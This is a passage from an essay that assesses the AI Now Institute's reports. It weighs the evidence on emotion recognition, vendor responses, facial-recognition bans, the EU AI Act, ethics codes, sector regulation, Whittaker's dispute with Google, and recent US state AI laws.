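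Barrett and colleagues also described two field studies of judo fighters who had just won their matches. Only 8 of 55 winners in one study, and 25 of 119 in the other, produced the smile with wrinkled eyes that supposedly shows real happiness. Interaction with the audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' own reports of happiness did.

Even if angry people reliably scowled, an employer could not tell whether a scowling applicant was angry without knowing how often people scowl for other reasons. Barrett told the Association for Psychological Science that people scowl about 25% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they concentrate or have a stomach ache. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 applicants are angry and 10 of those 40 scowl. If just 5% of the other 960 scowl, that adds 48 people, so only 10 of the 58 scowling applicants (17%) are angry. The 40 and the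 5% are invented, because most studies don't report how often an expression appears without the emotion.

Many studies of how people read faces ask participants to pick an emotion from a short list, which pushes them towards the expected answer. When researchers let people use their own words, agreement falls. Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that supposedly shows fear. Barrett and colleagues found no study that had measured the spontaneous expressions of people in small, remote societies.

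Later research has mostly agreed with them. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* cites a newer meta-analysis that found a modest to low match between people's faces and the emotions they reported. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* examined photos of actors responding to detailed scenarios. The actors portrayed only three of 13 kinds of emotion (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

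The best evidence on the other side is *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, which used 2,185 emotionally evocative videos in North America, Europe and Japan. The researchers could predict very accurately from viewers' faces what people felt on average in response to each video. They also found that facial movements largely meant the same thing across these cultures. These findings might be useful to an advertiser, but they are less useful to an employer judging one applicant, because individuals varied a great deal.

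### Does the review justify a ban?

Barrett and colleagues concluded that facial movements are not reliable or specific enough to justify inferring a person's emotional state. They also wrote that the movements carry information, and that their meaning depends on context. These findings don't fit the 2018 report's description of affect recognition as "debunked pseudoscience". The 2019 recommendation's phrase, "contested scientific foundations", is closer to the evidence.

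Weak evidence justifies a ban only if we add a further principle, for example that nobody should make an important decision about someone with a test that doesn't work on individuals. Most people would probably accept that for a medical test, and a hiring test seems no different. But the principle supports a ban only while the evidence stays weak. A vendor that could show its software worked, perhaps by adding voice, posture and context, would have a reasonable case for an exception. The psychologists Alan Cowen, Disa Sauter, Jessica Tracy and Dacher Keltner proposed studying emotion in this broader way in an article published alongside the review.

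The review also covers less than the ban does. The Institute's definition of affect recognition includes claims about personality and mental health, and Crawford told the BBC that the technology also analyses tone of voice and the way people walk. The review looked only at facial movements and six emotions, so it can't show whether those methods work. For those methods, the Institute's case depends on requiring vendors to prove their claims.

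### How vendors replied

HireVue, which sold video interviews to employers such as Hilton and Unilever, was the best-known target. Its software analysed applicants' facial movements, tone of voice and speech, and applicants did not see their scores. In Reuters' *Researchers criticise AI software that predicts emotions*, the company said it had not seen the AI Now report. Its spokesperson said the technology had helped many candidates by removing "very significant human bias" from hiring. Barrett and colleagues found that people are also poor at reading emotions from faces. This gives the claim some support, but it doesn't show that the software is any better than people.

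Amazon told Reuters that its Rekognition software judges only what a face looks like and doesn't claim to show what the person feels. Yet it labelled faces with words such as "angry" and "sad", which a customer would naturally take as feelings. Barrett and colleagues recommended neutral words for this reason, such as "scowl" instead of "expression of anger". Microsoft did not respond.

Other replies appeared in the BBC's *Emotion-detecting tech should be restricted by law*. Oxygen Forensics, which offered emotion detection to the police, said the technology gave investigators "additional insight". Cogito's software analyses voices to help call-centre staff notice when a customer is upset. Its chief executive, Joshua Feast, conceded that the industry needed more proof before machines could make decisions based on emotion. Charles Nduka supported regulation. His company, Emteq, was working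 on emotion detection for virtual-reality headsets and was not among the Institute's targets. He pointed out that someone may frown because the sun is in their eyes, and he asked lawmakers to spare medical uses.

### Microsoft, the cities and Congress

Biometric Update's *AI Now Institute calls for regulation of facial recognition* noted that the 2018 report came out days after Microsoft's latest call for regulation. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had first asked for it in July 2018, and Whittaker and colleagues cited him. But Microsoft and AI Now wanted different laws. In December Smith proposed letting shops that put up a clear notice treat everyone who entered as having consented, while Whittaker and colleagues wrote in their recommendation that public notice was not enough.

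San Francisco banned its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition in May 2019. Somerville, Massachusetts, and Oakland, California, followed that summer. These bans came before the Institute proposed its moratorium, so they can't have resulted from it. They resemble the community right to refuse proposed in 2018, but the San Francisco ordinance does not credit AI Now. Most city bans did not cover private companies, but in September 2020 Portland, Oregon, also barred companies from using the technology in places open to the public. Some bans did not last. New Orleans adopted one in December 2020, but in 2022 it again let its police use facial recognition for serious crimes.

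On 15 January 2020, a month after the last report, Whittaker testified on facial recognition before the House Committee on Oversight and Reform and asked for a halt to its use in sensitive settings. That June, Democrats in both houses introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from using the technology, but it never reached a floor vote.

### Company withdrawals

Three large companies had announced limits on their sales of facial recognition earlier in June 2020, within three weeks of the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer. IBM told Congress that it had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon announced a one-year pause on police use of Rekognition, which it later extended indefinitely, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until there was a national law. In 2018, AI Now had joined the ACLU and more than 30 other groups in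 asking Amazon to stop selling facial recognition to governments. Neither IBM's letter nor Amazon's statement credits the Institute, and the protests over Floyd's death explain the timing better than AI Now's December 2019 report does. In November 2021, Facebook shut down the photo-tagging system that had led to the Illinois settlement.

HireVue announced in January 2021 that it had stopped analysing applicants' faces. Its chief executive said the feature had not been worth the concern it caused. AI Now had raised some of that concern, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a non-profit, had also filed a complaint about the company with the FTC.

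Microsoft came closest to the Institute's argument in June 2022, when it withdrew the features of its face software that guessed emotions. One reason it gave was the lack of scientific agreement on what "emotions" are. Barrett and colleagues recorded that, a few years earlier, Microsoft's website had described facial expressions of emotion as universal. Microsoft credited experts "inside and outside the company" without naming them. Crawford worked at Microsoft Research, so she may have been one of them, but there is no public record of it.

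### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025 and was still in force in 2026. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU rule covers two of the Institute's four examples from 2019, hiring and student performance. It applies there even when no important decision follows, so it would cover a webcam used only to show a teacher the mood of the class. It covers voices as well as faces. It doesn't cover insurance pricing or software that assesses patients' pain, because the Act does not treat pain as an emotion. The European Parliament had wanted to include the police and border guards, but the final text left them out, so they can still use emotion recognition,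 subject to the Act's rules for high-risk systems.

Some of the vendors' replies from 2019 are surprisingly consistent with the Act. It includes the medical exception Nduka wanted. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a call centre may analyse its customers' emotions, as Cogito's software does, but not those of its staff. The Act also contains a version of Amazon's distinction, since software that only detects a smile or a frown is not emotion recognition unless someone uses it to infer a feeling.

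The Act does not credit AI Now. Its explanation of the prohibition lists "limited reliability, the lack of specificity and the limited generalisability" as the technology's main shortcomings. Barrett and colleagues named the same three problems in the same order, so the drafters probably drew on the review, directly or through someone who had read it. The AI Now report may have helped bring the review to the drafters' attention, but they could just as easily have found it without the Institute.

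## Recommendations to companies and their regulators

AI Now also wanted rules for AI companies in general, which would go further than the EU's prohibition of one use of one kind of software. The rules were meant to close the "accountability gap" between those who profit from AI and those it harms. Whittaker and colleagues blamed the gap on weak regulation, a few companies' control of the industry, poor governance inside those companies, their power over the people they serve, and the cultural distance between engineers and the public. One of their examples was the education company Pearson, which added psychological messages to a learning program to see how 9,000 students would respond, without the knowledge of the students, their parents or their teachers.

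Many companies had answered this sort of criticism by adopting codes of ethics. Whittaker and colleagues argued that codes change little unless someone enforces them, and that companies' internal governance was failing to enforce them, so pressure had to come from regulators, outside auditors and employees. They saw some value in codes as a standard for judging companies, but the public can usually judge only after a company has acted, and cannot reverse its decision. They also feared that codes would make legislation seem less necessary.

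### Do codes of ethics change decisions?

In their summary, Whittaker and colleagues wrote that "studies show" ethics codes have little measurable effect on software development, but in the report itself they cited only one study. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine starting a job at a fictional company. The researchers told about half the participants, chosen at random, that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the rest that it rested on the ACM code and showed them a short version. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas and, for each, chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

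The code made no statistically significant difference to students' or professionals' answers to any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company's cars detected emissions tests and polluted less during them. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code were willing to write software that evades a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who hadn't seen it.

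This is decent evidence that showing people a code once does little, but the study was small. In the dilemma about collecting user data, 56% of the people with the code chose the second action, against 42% of the others. That difference could be chance or a real effect that the study was too small to confirm. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured only what a written code adds to that. Participants reported what they would do, which may not be what they do at work.

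The 2018 report also left out some contrary evidence. McNamara and colleagues noted that several earlier studies in other fields had found fewer unethical decisions where there was a code of ethics, while others had found no effect. Later writing on software has tended to agree with AI Now. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites several more studies to support the view that guidelines alone don't change professionals' decisions. A likely reason, given in *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), is that codes often don't tell developers what to do.

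None of this shows that enforcement would fix the problem, since McNamara and colleagues did not test an enforced code. Their most promising result was that none of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would. Students who follow the news may be more careful anyway, but it is possible that students learn more from a famous scandal than from a list of principles.

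Google's handling of its own ethics code is better evidence for the Institute's view. In June 2018, after employees protested against Project Maven, the company published principles for AI and a list of things it would not build, including weapons and technology that violates human rights. Within two months, journalists revealed that Google was developing a censored search engine for China. Whittaker (2019), in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker*, told Congress there were signs that Google had since cancelled the search engine after protests by its staff and the public.

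In one counterexample, Google withdrew from the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract and cited its internal policies on AI, as Vanian (2018) reported in *Some Artificial Intelligence Should Be Regulated, Research Group Says*. Employees were protesting at the time, so it is hard to tell whether the policies changed the decision or just helped management explain it. In February 2025 Google deleted its list of things it would not build, and nobody outside the company had the power to stop it.

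### What AI Now asked companies to do

In the 2017 report, Campolo and colleagues recommended that companies run trials for bias and error before releasing a system, and publish the methods and results. They also recommended that companies monitor how the system works in different places and communities after release. This monitoring matters because a system can pass its trials and then fail with people the testers didn't think of. The report did not specify who would decide whether a trial had gone badly enough to stop a release.

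In 2018 the Institute turned to how companies are governed. Its third recommendation was that they put ordinary employees on their boards of directors, set up ethics boards with outside members, and let independent experts audit important systems and publish their findings. An employee on the board could learn about a contract like Project Maven before the press reported it, but the other directors could still outvote them. The independent experts would probably matter more, since they could tell the public.

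Google soon set up an outside AI ethics council, but dissolved it in April 2019 after employees objected to one member, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. According to the ACLU's *There's a Battle Brewing at Google Over Employee Speech*, Whittaker was among the protesters. The 2018 report had criticized Google for not naming an ethics board, but its recommendation did not specify who should choose the members.

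The fifth recommendation was that companies should tell employees what they are working on, let them refuse on grounds of conscience, and protect them if they organise or report wrongdoing in the public interest. The 2019 report repeated the demand and pointed out that an engineer may build a program that recognises objects in aerial photographs without knowing whether a customer will use it for disaster relief or for choosing targets. The AI Now Institute therefore wanted companies to let workers track where their work ended up. That would be difficult for a company that sells the same software to thousands of customers, and harder still if some of the contracts were secret.

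The sixth recommendation was that consumer protection agencies apply truth-in-advertising law to AI. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which the report discusses, shows why. IBM marketed the program as a help to cancer doctors, but reporters obtained internal documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" treatment recommendations. The sixth recommendation was probably the easiest to carry out, because the law already existed.

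The eighth recommendation called for an account of the "full stack supply chain", meaning everything that goes into an AI system, including training data, test data, models, energy and the low-paid workers who label images. Crawford and the researcher Vladan Joler had attempted a similar account of a single Amazon Echo speaker, from lithium mines in Bolivia to electronic waste in Ghana. Whittaker and colleagues called such an account necessary for responsible auditing, which is true of the data and the models. An auditor checking a hiring program for bias needs to know where its training data came from, but not where the lithium came from. It is also reasonable to ask for disclosure about the mines and the labelling work, but for other reasons.

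In 2017 the Institute also asked companies and universities for data on how many women and minorities worked in AI. A year later it reported that women made up 10% of Google's AI research staff and 15% of Facebook's, and argued that recruitment wouldn't help much if the people hired then faced harassment or lower pay. The Institute had also called for research on workplace monitoring in 2017. By 2019 it wanted workers, with the help of unions, to be able to contest software that set their productivity targets or cut their wages.

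The 2019 report added two demands, one on climate and one on health data. It called on governments to make large AI providers disclose the climate impact of their work, separately from any offsets they buy. It also called on lawmakers to require informed consent for the use of any personal data in health-related AI. The Institute objected to engineers building training sets by copying whatever is public, but such a broad consent rule could also prevent useful research on old medical records, because the patients may be impossible to trace.

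### Regulation by sector

The 2018 report's first recommendation was to regulate AI through the agencies that already oversee fields such as health, education and criminal justice, and to give those agencies more power to audit and monitor it. Whittaker and colleagues doubted that a national AI safety body would have the expertise, and offered the US aviation and road safety regulators as models. Vanian featured this recommendation prominently in Fortune's coverage of the launch.

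The main argument for having each field's existing regulator oversee AI is that the danger depends on the use. A wrong guess about a face matters far more in a police investigation than in a video game. A health regulator also knows what doctors do with a test result, how often they are wrong without the software, and what the law already requires of them. A new AI agency would have to learn all this for every field at once.

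One argument against regulating AI sector by sector is that the same product can appear in many sectors. Whittaker told Congress that most AI start-ups depended on computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and that large companies license ready-made AI to other businesses, often under confidentiality agreements. A flaw in a licensed model may show up in a hospital, a bank and a school. Each sector's regulator would see a few odd results, and none would have authority over the supplier.

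Some people also have no agency with enough authority to protect them. Whittaker described tenants in Brooklyn whose landlord wanted to install facial recognition at the entrance. Their lawyer argued that the state housing agency lacked the authority to protect them properly. Agencies with expertise can also lack independence. A few months after the 2018 report, the aviation regulator faced investigations for having left much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 Max to the company's own employees.

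The Institute didn't follow its principle strictly. In its first recommendation it called for an approach that "does not prioritize the technology", but in its second it asked for national laws on one technology, facial recognition. The two approaches are compatible if sector agencies regulate uses and a general law covers suppliers. This combination seems a better policy than either approach alone, and it fits the Institute's other demands better than the first recommendation does.

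### Whittaker's departure from Google

Whittaker was by this time a leading organiser of the protests at Google. In 2018, employees persuaded the company not to renew its Project Maven contract. That November, 20,000 of them walked out over its handling of sexual harassment, including a $90 million payment to an executive who left after an accusation. Within days, Google stopped requiring employees to take sexual harassment complaints to private arbitration, and the following February it dropped the requirement for all disputes.

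In April 2019 Whittaker and another organiser, Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliation in an internal letter. *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts* (Kowitt, 2019) reports that Whittaker wrote that managers had told her her role would change dramatically, and that to stay she would have to give up her work on AI ethics, including at AI Now. Stapleton wrote that her managers had told her she would be demoted, and reversed this only after she hired a lawyer. Google replied that it often gives employees new assignments as its needs change, and that "There has been no retaliation here." The reply did not address whether anyone had told Whittaker to leave AI Now.

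About 10,000 employees watched the two women's meeting on the subject, according to an internal post that Fortune (2019) described. Whittaker left in July. In her farewell note, *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye*, she wrote that her presence "at the table" had been more about the appearance of debate than about dealing with the company's problems. Each side had an interest in its own version of events, and the public evidence doesn't establish why Google wanted to change her job.

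Three weeks before she left, on 26 June, Whittaker testified to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology as co-founder of AI Now. She told the members that protests by workers were one of the main ways of holding AI companies to account, and that this was not enough. She asked Congress for four things:

1. Impact assessments for AI in companies as well as government, before anyone buys or uses a system.
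2. An end to trade secrecy claims that block oversight.
3. Public disclosure of the AI involved in decisions about consumers, with the name of the vendor.
4. Stronger protection for whistleblowers and conscientious objectors in technology companies.

All four apply across sectors. Whittaker also told the committee that Canada had adopted the Institute's impact assessment framework, but this claim comes from AI Now rather than from the Canadian drafters.

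### The founders' independence

Until July 2019, both founders worked for companies they were criticising. Readers could fairly ask whether they were harder on their employers' competitors, or avoided the proposals that would hurt their employers most. It might also have suited Google and Microsoft to employ well-known critics, and Whittaker came close to admitting this about Google in her farewell note.

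The ACLU, which disclosed that it was an AI Now partner, took a kinder view. It had seen the founders' position as a sign that Google and Microsoft could tolerate dissent, and thought the retaliation claims put Google's tolerance in doubt. The 2018 report also gives some reason to trust the founders, because its longest example of a company failing to follow its ethics code is Google, where the lead author worked.

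Whittaker and colleagues named the concentration of the industry as a cause of the accountability gap, but none of their ten recommendations would have broken up a large company or stopped it from buying competitors. Whittaker's job at Google and Crawford's at Microsoft could well explain the omission. However, the 2019 report, which came out after Whittaker had left Google, doesn't recommend such measures either. This suggests that Whittaker's job was not the only reason, though the comparison isn't conclusive because Crawford was still at Microsoft.

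### US practice from 2024 to 2026

US practice has come closest to the recommendations on truth in advertising. In September 2024 the FTC announced five cases involving AI. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. That December the commission acted against IntelliVision for claiming, without adequate evidence, that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The cases continued under President Trump. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when its accuracy in tests was 53%.

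These cases resemble what AI Now recommended in 2018, but the FTC had already policed false advertising for decades, and the AI Now authors who advised the commission had left before it announced the cases. False-advertising law also covers only what a company claims, so it would not have helped the Arkansas patients, who lost care because of a program that nobody had advertised to them.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, covered employees can sue over retaliation and recover legal fees. But SB 53 covers only employees whose job is to deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it mainly protects warnings about catastrophic dangers. It gives no right to refuse a military project and wouldn't have covered Whittaker's dispute with Google. The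 law also had more immediate precedents than AI Now's report, such as a June 2024 open letter in which current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for the freedom to warn the public.

Employees seem to have less influence than in 2018, when more than 3,000 people at Google signed the letter against Project Maven. In May 2026 a researcher at Google DeepMind told Fortune (2026) that a letter against military uses of the company's AI had about 1,000 signatures. Fortune also quoted an employee who found it harder to organise inside the company than before.

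Illinois went further than California on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed on 6 July 2026, is the first US state law to require them, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks. AI Now wanted a broader check, in which outside experts would examine the systems themselves and publish their findings. An auditor that the company chooses and pays may also be reluctant to upset it. Like the California law, the act protects whistleblowers, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that it also creates confidential channels for their reports.

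Both state laws depart from regulation by sector by covering companies that train the most powerful models, whatever their customers do with them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties. In Illinois, the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency oversee compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The laws therefore reach suppliers that no sector agency oversees, at least for catastrophic risks. But neither law covers a company that makes a simple scoring program for welfare offices or employers, however much harm the program does.
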